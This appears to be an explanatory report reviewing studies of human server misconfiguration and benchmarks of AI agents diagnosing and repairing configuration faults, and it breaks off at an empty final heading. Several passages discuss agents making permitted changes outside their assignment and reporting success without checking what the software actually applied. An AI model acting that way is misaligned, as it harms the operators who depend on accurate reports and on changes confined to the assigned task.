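# What Studies of Human Misconfiguration Predict About AI Agents as System Administrators

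## Configuration errors and the studies that counted them

Server software leaves many decisions to whoever runs it, such as how much memory a database may use, which network port a web server listens on, and who may log in. These decisions make up the software's configuration. Each is made by setting a configuration parameter, a named setting that changes how the software behaves without a change to its code. In Apache Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data across many machines, the parameter `hadoop.tmp.dir` must be set to a valid directory path. A misconfiguration is a setting, or a combination of settings, that makes software behave in a way its operator did not intend. Misconfigurations are common and can be expensive. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that they accounted for 27% of technical support cases at a large American storage company, and describes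 one at Microsoft that cut western European customers off from the Azure cloud for more than two hours.

A system administrator, or operator, chooses configuration values and keeps changing them as traffic grows, machines wear out and new versions arrive. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into four stages, any of which can introduce mistakes. First, the operator reads the documentation and works out what the surrounding machines provide. Second, the operator chooses the values. Third, the software reads and checks those values, and may print an error or substitute a value from its own code. Fourth, the settings take effect, and the operator finds out whether the result matches the plan.

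AI agents now do part of this job. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reported in December that agents are changing how companies respond to outages and helping smaller teams find root causes and patch faster. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that take an alert all the way to a proposed code change without routine human intervention. Because they only propose the change, they are not fully agent administrators, meaning AI systems that change the settings, permissions or resources of live computer systems through tools, with little or no human approval per step. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rated language models as superhuman at reading logs but weaker at telling a cause from a coincidence.

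When an agent takes over the job, the software, its parameters and its manuals stay the same, but who reads the manual changes, and so does the number of commands issued before a person looks at the result. An agent learns about the task only from its instructions and from what its tools return. A human administrator usually knows much more, such as which server belongs to the accounts department and why nobody touches it in the last week of the quarter.

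### Scope, permission, assignment and default

Suppose a company runs twenty web servers and asks its administrator to lengthen the time-out on server 7. The assignment is that change and nothing else. Permission is what the system technically allows the administrator to do, and it is usually wider than the assignment. In this example, the administrator's account can edit files on all twenty servers.

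Scope is the set of machines, users, files or services that a setting or an action affects. A line in server 7's own file has a scope of one machine, but the same line in a template that all twenty servers copy has a scope of twenty. If an administrator whose task covers only server 7 edits the template by accident, the edit is a scope error because it reaches further than the administrator meant. It is also a scope violation because it changes nineteen servers outside the task. A scope violation can also occur without a scope error. If the administrator deliberately restarts server 8 to free memory, the restart has the intended scope but is still a violation, even though the system permitted it.

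A default is the value software uses when the operator gives none, or gives one it cannot accept. MySQL, a widely used database, sets aside 128 megabytes for its main memory buffer unless the operator changes it. That is too little for many workloads, and Liu and colleagues describe a MySQL server that kept shutting itself down for this reason. Wilson (2016), in *Too Many Knobs*, summarised a study of thousands of storage customers and hundreds of open-source users in which up to 53.3% of configuration errors came from wrongly keeping the default.

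### Operators as a cause of failure

Researchers began counting operator mistakes to learn why large systems go down. In 1986 Jim Gray attributed 42% of failures in Tandem's fault-tolerant computers to operators and 25% to software. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examined failures at three large internet services, which it called Online (a portal), Content (a hosting service) and ReadMostly. Online and Content gave the researchers access to their problem-tracking databases, and ReadMostly supplied the reports its staff wrote after major outages. The study treated operators as a component of the system, like hardware, software and the network, and attributed each outage to the first component that failed.

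Operator error was the largest cause of outages at Online and Content, in proportions that Oppenheimer and colleagues call "strikingly similar" to Gray's, but at ReadMostly network trouble caused 76% of outages. At all three services, more than half of the operator errors behind outages were misconfigurations, and at one of them nearly all were. Most happened during ordinary maintenance, while staff were adding machines or upgrading software, and a minority happened while someone was repairing another fault.

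Operators caused a large share of the outages, but hardware and software problems outnumbered operator errors among component failures. Online recorded 296 component failures, of which 40 became outages, and Content recorded 205, of which 56 did. Redundancy hid most of the hardware and software problems from users. A spare can take over when a disk fails, but no spare helps when an operator makes a mistake in a file that governs the whole service. Oppenheimer and colleagues say operators tend to work on such files, though this is a qualitative reading of the records, not a measurement. If they are right, operators' share of outages reflects the scope of their actions at least as much as the number of their mistakes, and an agent's edits to the same files have the same scope.

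Even the label "operator error" takes some judgement to apply. The researchers tell of a tape backup that had not run for a year and a half because of a configuration problem. Nobody hurried to fix it, since a second machine received a copy of the data every night. Then the disk with the primary copy failed. Later that evening an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine before anyone realised that it now held the only copy. Oppenheimer and colleagues count both the neglected tape and the wipe as operator errors, though "arguably understandable ones". Nothing suggests that the operator lacked permission or mistyped a command. What the operator lacked was one fact about the current state of the system. (The data in question was the problem-tracking database that the researchers were in the middle of studying.)

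### Two catalogues of misconfigurations

Outage studies show that configuration matters but not much about what people get wrong. To find out, Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) collected 546 misconfigurations for *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*. Of these, 309 came from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers. The other 237 came from four open-source systems: CentOS (a version of Linux), MySQL, the Apache web server, and OpenLDAP, which stores directories of users. In their conference talk, they describe a random sample of resolved cases from the previous two years. They checked one another's classifications and asked developers for help.

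Mistakes in setting parameters made up 70.0 to 85.5% of the cases, depending on the system. The rest involved incompatible versions or wrongly set up components. Of the parameter mistakes, 38.1 to 53.7% were illegal, meaning that the value broke a format or a rule. For example, the storage system accepts only lower-case letters in a certain name, and a customer had entered `iqn_DEV_domain`. Other parameter mistakes involved legal values that did not suit the operator's purpose. MySQL accepts `AutoCommit = True`, which makes it save every change immediately, and this is slow on some workloads. A checking program can reject the capital letters using the naming rule alone, but it would need information about the operator's purpose to reject `AutoCommit = True`.

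Multiplying the two shares for each system shows that illegal values account for roughly 27 to 43% of all the misconfigurations. A perfect detector of illegal values would therefore have missed more than half of the cases in each of the five systems.

The illegal values in Yin and colleagues' study include values that contradict each other as well as simple typing errors. These contradictions make up 12.2 to 29.7% of parameter mistakes. In one example, the web language PHP may hold 400 connections open to a MySQL database whose own limit is 300, though each file looks fine when read alone. More broadly, 21.7 to 57.3% of the misconfigurations involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on a different machine. A human or AI administrator who looks at only one file will not find these errors.

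Most errors surfaced when a customer first set something up. In the more complex systems, though, some occurred in setups that had worked before (16.7% of cases in one system and 32.4% in another), which matters to anyone who wants to hand a running system to an agent. The damage was usually partial, but between 9.7% and 27.3% of the errors made the system completely unavailable.

Thirteen years later, Liu and colleagues sorted 823 cases by root cause. They argued that the earlier categories reveal little about causes. In their example, a system runs out of memory on a large data set because someone set `memory_limit` very low. Under the earlier scheme, this would count, ambiguously, as a component problem.

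| Root cause | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation: the setting breaks a rule that the developers laid down | 111 | 13.49% | `query_cache_size-128M`, with a hyphen where MySQL needs an equals sign |
| Resource unavailability: the setting relies on a file, port or other resource that the software cannot use | 240 | 29.16% | Apache cannot start because another program already occupies its port |
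| Component dependency: the parts do not fit together | 119 | 14.46% | Nginx, a web server, needs version 1.1.1 of an encryption library and the machine has 1.0.2k |
| Misunderstood effects: the software accepts the setting and does something the operator did not expect | 353 | 42.89% | Private media files stay open to anyone who has the address |

Carelessness explains 36 of the 52 syntax errors. Of the 240 resource problems, 165 involved an address or path that led to nothing, and in 58 a security policy such as a firewall blocked access. Of the 56 cases in which component versions conflicted, 32 followed a software upgrade, so settings that had been correct could stop working. In another 26 cases, a setting was in the wrong file or the wrong place within a file. Of the 353 misunderstandings, 317 caused failures with no error message.

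Rule-breaking accounts for 27 to 43% of the cases in one catalogue and 13% in the other. This difference doesn't show whether software has become better at catching illegal values or operators have become more careful, because the catalogues use different categories and cover different people. Liu and colleagues classify a port number that another program already uses as a resource problem, while the older scheme might well count it as an illegal value. One catalogue draws heavily on the paying customers of a storage company, and the other on people who post questions online. In both, however, most misconfigurations break no format and no stated rule.

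### Tickets, forum questions and what they leave out

A mistake gets into a catalogue like these only if somebody notices it, can't fix it alone, and asks for help. If an administrator mistypes a value, reads the error message and corrects it within a minute, the mistake is never recorded. Yin and colleagues say in their talk that they studied only errors that users reported, and only in server systems. Easy mistakes probably make up a much larger share of errors in practice than in the catalogues, and baffling ones a smaller share.

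Liu and colleagues used an even narrower filter. They started with 168,054 questions from Stack Overflow, Server Fault, GitHub, mailing lists and official forums. They searched these for phrases such as "configuration error", which left 2,313. They then dropped every question without an accepted answer, read the rest, and kept those that a change of settings had solved. Five computer science graduates sorted the cases over two person-months, spending at least 20 minutes on each and discussing their disagreements until they had assigned each case exactly one root cause.

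Both filters affect the result. Someone who mistakes a configuration problem for a bug may never write the word "configuration", and misunderstood settings are the most likely to look like bugs. Requiring an accepted answer removes the problems that nobody solved. It is hard to say what the four shares would be without these filters, but the 42.89% for misunderstood effects could well be too low.

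Liu and colleagues list further limits of their study. All the software is open source, many of the people asking for help were probably novices, and some of the cases, which run from 2003 to 2023, involve problems in old versions that developers have since fixed. The presence of novices matters most for comparisons with agents, because an agent that does better than the typical forum poster may still do worse than a professional operations team. Oppenheimer and colleagues did study professionals, but the operators often filled in the database forms incorrectly, giving a cause or starting time that contradicted their own written account of events. The researchers gave up on the forms and used the written accounts instead.

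These counts leave out errors that nobody notices, and there may be a great many of them. CIO Dive reported that companies told the security firm McAfee they had about 37 misconfiguration incidents a month in rented cloud infrastructure, while McAfee's own data showed closer to 3,500. McAfee sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. Its count may also include settings that depart from good practice but do what their owners wanted, which this report does not treat as misconfigurations. The gap would still be wide if McAfee's figure were reduced heavily for both reasons.

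Researchers still sample forum posts. A newer study, described by the Internet Society, draws on more than 251,000 Stack Overflow posts about security and privacy from 2008 to 2024. Forum posts are public and plentiful, and they contain operators' own descriptions of what went wrong, which few companies will release.

None of the three main studies counted the changes that went well, which is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to predict how agents will do. The studies report each error type's share of all errors, $e_k / \sum_j e_j$, where $e_k$ is the number of errors of type $k$. A forecast about agents needs the rate of errors per change, $e_k / n$, where $n$ is the number of changes administrators made, good and bad. Oppenheimer and colleagues come closest because they know how long their records run, with 40 outages in seven months at Online and 56 in three months at Content.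 These figures give outages per month but not errors per change, because they don't account for how many changes administrators made each month.

Shares can also mislead when errors become rarer. If an administrator avoided 100 of the 111 constraint violations among the 823 cases and made every other mistake as before, the total would fall to 723, but the share of misunderstood effects would rise from 43 to 49%. A reader who saw only the percentages might think that this administrator understood the software less well. A catalogue of agents' errors that looks different from the human one could be misread in the same way. Finding out whether agents make fewer mistakes than people requires counting the attempts of both on comparable work.

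The studies are consistent with three views of what to expect from agent administrators. The first is that badly designed software causes most misconfigurations, so an agent that works with the same parameters and the same poor error messages will make much the same mistakes. The second is that the mistakes come from limited human attention and memory, so an agent that can read the whole manual before every change will make fewer of them. The third is that agents fail in a way the catalogues don't cover, by making valid, permitted changes to things nobody asked them to touch.

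## The view that badly designed software causes the errors

*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) makes the fullest argument for the first view, which blames the software rather than its operators. Xu and colleagues point out that a setting is an error only because it breaks a requirement the developers chose. The developers may have made that requirement needlessly strict, or never written it down.

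Developers also treat misconfiguration differently from other faults. They record software bugs in databases, test for them and release patches, and they write programs that keep working when a disk fails. When they find that a wrong setting caused a customer's problem, they often close the case without changing the code, so the next customer can make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues write that "human errors are a force of nature, too", so they want software to cope with operators' mistakes as it copes with broken disks.

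One of their examples is a commercial storage system that required the name of a machine's network adapter to be in lower case, the same kind of rule that `iqn_DEV_domain` broke in Yin and colleagues' catalogue. Two documents explained the rule, yet several customers broke it. One customer ended the name with `TARGET` in capitals, and the system then failed to recognise the storage. Finding the cause took 75 rounds of communication and ten collections of system logs. An error message naming the bad value would probably have saved most of that work.

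The other example is the directory server OpenLDAP, whose `listener-threads` parameter sets how many threads, or parallel strands of the program, handle connections. If an operator set it above 16, the server crashed after starting, with only the message "Segmentation fault", which means that a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to. The manual did not mention a limit. According to Xu and colleagues, at least two users took the crash for a bug, and the developer refused to change either the code or the manual because the setting was invalid.

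The record on OpenLDAP's public mailing lists is more complicated. Zhang (2012), apparently the study's second author, first reported a crash at a value of 8, below the limit, and asked whether it was a bug. Howard Chu, the project's chief architect, answered that the maximum was 16 and that a higher value made sense only on a machine with more than 1,024 processor cores. Zhang then conceded that the crash at 8 could not be reproduced.

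Five years later Chu had a machine that big, with 2,048 virtual processors. Testing on it required 64 listener threads, so Chu filed a report titled *SLAPD_MAX_DAEMON_THREADS is too small*. Gibson-Mount (2017), a colleague, suggested making the limit configurable and later marked the report as fixed by changes that Chu made in August 2020. The next month another operator, Marshall, reported a crash with listener-threads set to 8 in *Setting slapd.conf listener-threads > 1 causes Assertion failed*. The server had stopped at the same internal check that Zhang's debugger had shown in 2012, and the developers closed the report as a duplicate of the problem they had just fixed. Zhang and Marshall used different operating systems, so the match is only suggestive. But Zhang's first report may well have been right, in which case a fault in the code was treated as a user's mistake for eight years.

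### Breaking the rules on purpose

Two cases are too few to show how common such design is, so Xu and colleagues built SPEX, a program that works out a server's configuration rules from its source code. They ran it on the storage system and six open-source servers: Apache, MySQL, OpenLDAP, PostgreSQL (a database), VSFTP (a file-transfer server) and Squid (which forwards web requests and stores copies of pages). Together they have more than 2,500 parameters.

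A person first marks where the code copies settings from the configuration file into the program's variables. This takes little work because most programs copy them in one or two central places. For PostgreSQL, three lines of notes covered 82 parameters.

SPEX then follows each variable through the code and records what the program does with it. If the program passes the value to the function that opens files, the value must be a file path. If the program compares the value with 4 and 255 and resets anything outside those limits, the valid range is 4 to 255. A second pass looks for rules that connect two parameters, for example that a maximum must exceed a minimum, or that one setting has an effect only while another is on.

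In this way SPEX inferred 3,800 such rules, which the researchers call constraints. Of these, 2,345 concern a value's type, 1,155 its range, and 300 connect two parameters. The researchers checked all of them by hand and found accuracy above 90% in most cases.

A companion program, SPEX-INJ, then writes configuration files that each contain one mistake. In one file it gave MySQL a directory where a file name belonged. In another it set the minimum length of a searchable word to 25 letters and the maximum to 10. It starts the server with the faulty file and, if the server comes up, runs the server's own tests until one fails. Finally it searches the logs for a message that gives the parameter's name, its value or its place in the file. The server's reaction counts as good if there is such a message and bad otherwise, even if the server seems to run normally.

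SPEX-INJ found 743 bad reactions, all of which the researchers verified.

| What the server did, without pointing to the faulty setting | Cases | Share | Confirmed or fixed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed or hung | 26 | 3.5% | 21 |
| Exited early | 35 | 4.7% | 9 |
| Ran, but failed a test of its functions | 83 | 11.2% | 13 |
| Changed the value silently | 378 | 50.9% | 317 |
| Ignored the setting silently | 221 | 29.7% | 4 |
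| Total | 743 | 100% | 364 |

The last two reactions are silent failures, in which the software changes or ignores a setting without telling the operator. They make up 599 of the 743 cases, about 81%. In the other 19%, the operator at least learns that something is wrong, though the symptom may be misleading. For example, OpenLDAP started normally with its limit on incoming messages set to 1, but then dropped every client that made a request, and its log recorded only lost connections.

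The 81% should be read with caution. SPEX-INJ counts a case as silent when the server passes its tests, so a functional failure in a feature the tests don't cover would be wrongly counted as silent. Many of the ignored settings do nothing because a related setting is off, which some developers would call normal behaviour, and developers confirmed only 4 of the 221 cases. Without those 221, silent changes still make up 378 of 522 cases, or 72%. The experiment also broke rules for parameters that operators rarely change. It measures how software reacts to mistakes, not how often operators make them.

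The best evidence for the first view is how much servers differ. PostgreSQL silently changed a value in 1 case and Squid in 173, though Squid has less than 1.5 times as many parameters (335 against 231). PostgreSQL's developers must enter a type, a minimum and a maximum for every parameter in a central table, which lets the program check all of them in the same way. Operators have no part in that design choice. The table isn't enough by itself, since MySQL has a similar one and still silently changed values in 71 cases.

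SPEX also found inconsistent rules that make mistakes more likely. Most of Apache's size parameters are in bytes, but `MaxMemFree` is in kilobytes. In MySQL, 58 text parameters ignore case, but one is case-sensitive. Someone who has learned the pattern from the other parameters will apply it to the exception and get it wrong.

### How the developers replied

Xu and colleagues reported the problems to each program's maintainers. The storage company, where misconfigurations accounted for a third of customer issues, had already supplied its source code and tests, and its teams fixed or confirmed 77 cases. Squid's developers responded at once and rebuilt the shared code that reads settings, which improved the handling of more than 150 parameters. A single repair can resolve many cases, and 97 code changes were enough for all 364 confirmed cases.

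Other developers blamed the user. Some replied that the manual already covered the point, although MySQL's manual ran to 4,502 pages. One wrote that anyone who doesn't work carefully "should not maintain the server at all".

Chu gave a third kind of reply in October 2012. Xu had complained that OpenLDAP changed out-of-range values of `index_intlen`, a parameter for indexing numbers, to the nearest limit without a warning, and that the manual didn't give the allowed range. "Most users never need to adjust this value," Chu answered. "Those who do read the code." Chu also invited a patch. The following month Xu (2012) sent one that printed a warning, and commented that it was "too strong" to assume that all users read the source.

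Either the developers' attitude or their self-interest could explain the pattern of fixes. Three of the seven systems (Squid, MySQL and the storage system) account for 338 of the 364 confirmed cases, while OpenLDAP's developers confirmed none of their 17. Xu and colleagues observe that developers often see the value of handling misconfigurations only after the support costs or the failures become considerable. The storage company has a financial reason to act because it pays for every support call, while a volunteer project can leave users' questions to a forum.

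### More parameters than anyone uses

Two years later, Xu, Jin and colleagues asked in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* whether all these parameters were needed. This is the study Wilson summarised. It covers the settings of every customer running one version of a storage system, plus 260 MySQL and 168 Apache configurations that users posted online.

The storage system offered its customers 412 parameters. Only 25 of them (6.1%) had been changed by more than half of the customers, 223 (54.1%) had been changed by fewer than 1 customer in 100, and 96 had never been changed by anyone. The share of parameters that most users set was 10.0% in MySQL and 16.7% in Apache.

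The number of parameters keeps growing because adding one is easier than removing one. Hadoop's MapReduce component went from 17 parameters in 2006 to 173 in 2013. When Hadoop developers couldn't agree on a good value for one multiplier, they decided to let users choose it. Xu and colleagues searched the mailing list and the web and surveyed 15 Hadoop users, and found nobody who had ever set it. They estimate that hiding or removing 51.9% of the storage company's parameters and simplifying 19.7% of the rest would affect fewer than 1% of its customers.

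Surplus parameters make the useful ones harder to find. Of 620 problems that users reported, between 17.3% and 48.5%, depending on the system, came from people who did not know how to get the behaviour they wanted. In more than four-fifths of those cases, they had trouble finding the right parameter rather than choosing its value.

It is less clear that the surplus causes misconfigurations. Nearly all the errors that arose from wrongly keeping a default involved parameters that many people do set. In the storage system, only 3.2% of these errors involved a parameter that fewer than 5% of customers had changed, and in MySQL and Apache none did. Deleting the unused parameters would therefore have removed almost none of these errors directly. Xu and colleagues believe it would still have helped by leaving users less to read, but they acknowledge their data can't establish this.

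### Whether agents would make the same mistakes

If the trap is in the software, it stays there until a developer removes it, and the next operator to set that parameter, human or AI, will fall in. The prediction can be put in terms of errors per change:

$$\frac{e}{n} = \sum_t m_t f_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the average number of times per change that an operator meets trap $t$, and $f_t$ is the chance that the operator falls into it each time. In its strongest form, the view is that $f_t$ depends only on the software. If so, an AI agent that changed the same parameters as a human administrator would make the same mistakes equally often.

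This view is too strong for many traps, because $f_t$ also depends on what the operator has read. SPEX compared the rules it inferred with every place a user might have learned them, including manuals, error messages and parameter names. Of the 1,455 rules about ranges and about pairs of parameters, 85 were undocumented, 51 of them in VSFTP. The other 94% or so were written down somewhere, but people missed them because the manuals are thousands of pages long and they had other work. An agent can search the whole manual before each change, and it does not have to guess which word the manual uses. The search tool that Xu and colleagues tried in 2015 failed to connect "encrypt" with SSL, a common encryption protocol, but a current language model can easily make that connection.

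Source code can reveal much of what the manual omits. The OpenLDAP manual page that Arch Linux distributed in January 2026 still gave no range for `index_intlen`. Xu had found the range in a few lines of the program, and an agent could do the same. SPEX extracted thousands of rules from source code without information about what the programs were for. Chu assumed that people who adjust obscure parameters read the code. That was unrealistic, but it could be roughly true of agents.

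This has limits. The storage company's customers don't have its source code, and even an agent that has the code must suspect a hidden rule before it looks for one. After a crash, an agent can search for the cause and try again. But if the server silently replaces the value, the command appears to have worked, so the agent has no reason to investigate and will report success unless it checks which value the server is using.

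Preventing some configuration errors requires information from outside the program being configured. When Xu and colleagues applied SPEX to past cases from four systems, they judged that it could have helped prevent 24 to 38% of them. In another 8 to 26%, the broken rule connected two programs, which SPEX can't detect because it analyses one program at a time. In 18 to 38%, the setting broke no rule but wasn't what the user wanted. An agent that had read all of a program's source code would still need to know about the software it works with and the operator's purpose.

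The same cases are also evidence against blaming the software for every error. In 4 to 25% of them, the program printed a message that named the faulty parameter, and the user still asked for help. Xu and colleagues suggest that the wording may have been confusing. Perhaps it was, but if every message that fails to help is a design fault by definition, no misconfiguration could be evidence against the view.

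Agents may also meet different traps, which would change $m_t$. Human operators leave about half of the storage system's parameters alone, so they never discover what is wrong with them. The manual entries for eight Squid parameters include the warning "Are you crazy?" An agent that can see the algorithm and has been told to make the server faster might change them anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents change parameters that people avoid. If they do it often, SPEX's results, which cover both the parameters people commonly change and those they neglect, would describe an agent's working conditions better than a human's.

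Direct evidence about $f_t$ comes from language models that repair faulty settings. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) had three models correct files written in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure, while a checking program told them which faults remained. Opus repaired every insecure default, while Sonnet and Maverick repaired 20%. All three worked on the same files in the same language, so the software alone can't explain a gap of 80 percentage points. The samples are small, with only 12 missing-encryption faults, and correcting a fault that a checker has found is easier than noticing one unprompted. There is little evidence on unprompted noticing. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) catalogues coding agents' silent failures, and in 4 of them (2.4%) an agent left an insecure configuration value unchanged, but those agents were writing programs, not running servers.

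The Terraform experiments also give the first view some support. Together, the three models repaired 83% of the missing-encryption faults without the checker's feedback and 97% with it. The same models did better when they got better information about their mistakes, which is what Xu and colleagues had asked developers to provide for people.

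## The view that human limits cause the errors and agents will make fewer

Those who attribute misconfigurations to human limits accept that software contains traps, but think people fall into them because they mistype, forget, get tired and can't read everything relevant to a change. If these limits affect agents less, their chance of falling into a trap, $f_t$, should be much lower than people's. Misconfigurations would then become rarer even if developers never improved their software.

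### Slips and missing knowledge

A language model might make few typing mistakes, such as the careless slips that explain 36 of the 52 syntax errors in the catalogue by Liu and colleagues. But those 36 are only 4.4% of the 823 cases, so avoiding them all would leave most of the errors in place.

Missing knowledge explains far more. For *An HCI View of Configuration Problems*, Xu, Pandey and Klemmer sampled questions from Server Fault, a site for professional administrators, and sorted them by what the person was trying to do. In 52 of the 157 questions in their table (33%), the person was fixing or diagnosing an error. The rest were about difficulties rather than errors: 61 people were looking for a way to get the behaviour they wanted, 35 were choosing software, and 9 were reading manuals or checking a result. Choosing software isn't configuration, but difficulties still make up 57% of the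 other 122 questions.

An agent's breadth of knowledge should help with such difficulties. Xu and colleagues found that most people with a high reputation score on Server Fault had a low one on Stack Overflow, the equivalent site for programmers. Administrators usually don't read source code and programmers have little practice running servers, but a language model has learned from text written by both groups.

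The paper itself blames the interface. The manual is in one place and the configuration file in another, so the operator has to remember limits and side effects while editing. Xu and colleagues want the editing screen to show them. An agent that reads the manual, the file and the state of the machine before it makes a change gets much the same help without a new screen. The same evidence therefore fits both views, which disagree only about whether the software has to change. Neither remedy supplies a fact that nobody wrote down, such as which machine holds the only copy of last night's data. (The paper is also a draft, and contains a note about a survey its authors still planned to run.)

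### Fatigue and the case for agents on call

Tickets and forum posts rarely record how long an operator had been awake, so the catalogues can't show how many errors fatigue caused. The argument about fatigue comes mainly from engineers who take turns being on call to answer alerts at any hour.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should be the first responders to outages. Tane says companies set their alerts to go off only for large problems because waking an engineer is so disruptive, and so nobody looks at a response time that has crept up by 3%. An agent can look at it for almost nothing, so a company could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty. The agent would dismiss false alarms, test several explanations of a real fault at once and write a fix. If it could not solve the problem, it would page an engineer and hand over the evidence it had gathered.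 Tane would also have agents check every proposed change for possible harm before it takes effect, a job people do less well when tired.

Tane founded a company, Polylane, on this premise, as Hochstein notes in a sceptical reply, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Tane's essay has no measurements, but it proposes giving an agent read-only access, letting it analyse a company's noisiest alert for two weeks, and counting how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent missed. This trial would test the agent's diagnoses, but not what it might break if it could also make changes.

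Anthropic has gone further with its own build and test systems. *Claude on call* describes an agent that reads every relevant alert, decides whether to page someone, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The agent also keeps a file of lessons from past incidents, which supplies some of the local knowledge a new administrator would lack. In one entry, the engineer who built the agent had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file before looking at the measurements. The engineer says the agent isn't always right the first time either.

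At Anthropic, the agent usually proposes its fix as a code change, which the engineer on call reviews and merges. Tane also expects engineers to approve or reject proposed fixes. This saves hours of investigation, but the last check still depends on a person's attention, and a tired engineer can approve a bad change as easily as write one. If agents propose many more changes than people did, reviewers could become the new bottleneck.

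### Repairing faults in files

The best quantitative evidence for this view comes from experiments on configuration files. Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster of machines, following files that describe what should run and with which privileges. Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, collected 10,000 such files containing 13,495 misconfigurations, such as containers with unnecessary privileges or no memory limit. They had six language models repair the files under four conditions. A repair counted as successful if the file followed Kubernetes' official format and three checking programs found no faults in it.

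| What the model had to work with | Corrected by the weakest model | Corrected by GPT-5.4 | Unreadable files from GPT-5.4 | New misconfigurations from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty file alone | 7.65% | 44.38% | 30.49% | 391 |
| The file and the type of fault | 81.37% | 89.90% | 1.83% | 519 |
| The file, the type and a description | 82.24% | 90.62% | 1.52% | 392 |
| All of these, plus Kubecurity | 93.98% | 98.60% | 0.21% | 79 |

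Kubecurity, the researchers' program, uses fixed rules to repair formatting errors before and after the model runs. It narrowed the gap between the weakest and strongest models from 8.4 to 4.6 percentage points.

The largest gain came from a short label for the fault, such as "TLS not enforced" for a missing encryption requirement. Part of that gain probably has nothing to do with noticing faults. When the models had only the file, Kubernetes couldn't read between 30% and 61% of their answers, but it could read almost all of them once the prompt named the fault. Naming a fault shouldn't help a model indent a file correctly, so the change in the prompt may also have affected the form of the answers. Counting only readable answers, the gap is smaller than the table suggests but still large. GPT-5.4 corrected the fault in about 64% of these answers without the label and 91% with it.

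Some repairs introduced new faults. When the prompt named the fault, each model added between 224 and 519 misconfigurations, or 1.7 to 3.8 for every 100 in the original files. GPT-5.4 corrected the most and also added the most. With Kubecurity, each model added between 21 and 127, or fewer than 1 per 100. The study also reports that the longer descriptions reduced new faults, but this is doubtful because the counts for that condition look like a copying error. They match the file-only counts exactly for five models and differ by one for the sixth.

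For a rough human comparison, Ghorab and colleagues also examined 73 software projects that had published both an early and a stable version of their Kubernetes files. The early versions contained 336 misconfigurations. By the stable version, the developers had corrected 72 (21%) and added 21 new ones, or about 6 for every 100 in the early versions. They corrected 55% of the faults in resource limits and health checks but only 16% of those in access and privileges. The models did better when they were told what to fix, but nobody had given the developers a list of faults, and some developers may have wanted a setting that the checkers reject.

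A file that passes the checkers may still not work. For example, Ghorab and colleagues recommend making a container's file system read-only, which would break a program that needs to write temporary files there. They acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee how a repaired file will behave in a running cluster.

### Finding faults in a live system

An administrator responding to an outage usually doesn't know what kind of fault caused it or which file contains the fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this harder job. Tianyin Xu, who led the study that traced misconfigurations to software, co-wrote the paper. SREGym runs sample applications, such as a social network and a train-ticket service, on a live Kubernetes cluster and then introduces a fault. Its 90 problems include wrong settings, faulty code, overloads and failing disks. The agent can read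 measurements and logs and run any command in Kubernetes' command-line tool.

The agent submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions about whether it names the right component, the right fault and the right extent of the damage. At least seven answers must be yes. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, these grades agreed with a human expert's 95% of the time. After the repair, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

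Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times without noise and three times with it, where noise means the brief, unrelated disturbances that busy systems produce. They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, a research agent designed to handle outages.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run | Both in one run, with noise |
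|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as hardware faults and multiple faults that interact. Agents did worse on these, both diagnosing the failure correctly and repairing it in 10 to 28% of quiet runs.

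The agents most often failed by stopping at the first plausible explanation. In one problem, the application's front end was missing a required setting. Stratus attributed the failure to a low memory limit on a different component, Claude Code attributed it to the tool that records request traces, and neither inspected the front end. In another, a program kept crashing because someone had changed the password of a database it depended on. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause, then settled on a shortage of memory.

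Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer would pursue several explanations at once, but they didn't test any humans. The engineer in Anthropic's account made a similar mistake by trusting a configuration file before checking the measurements.

In some of these failures, the agents probably had the knowledge they needed and did not use it. When a disk returned intermittent errors, the agents did not identify the fault in any of the nine quiet runs. They blamed the application for handling the errors badly and never proposed examining the disk. Checking a disk's error records is standard advice that the models had almost certainly seen in training.

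Reading more does not seem to fix this. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on saved records of Kubernetes incidents in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%. The test penalises models for naming extra causes, and a comparison between two models can't show how more turns would affect either one. In SREGym, too, the agents that used the most text did not have the highest success rates. Agents can read for longer than people, but they also have to judge which findings matter. This fits Palcuie's observation that models are better at reading logs than at telling a cause from a coincidence.

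Under quiet conditions, 16 to 32% of each agent's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others noticed that the problem persisted and tried again. An administrator that doesn't tire has the advantage of being able to keep trying, but each failed attempt also changes a live system.

### Newer results

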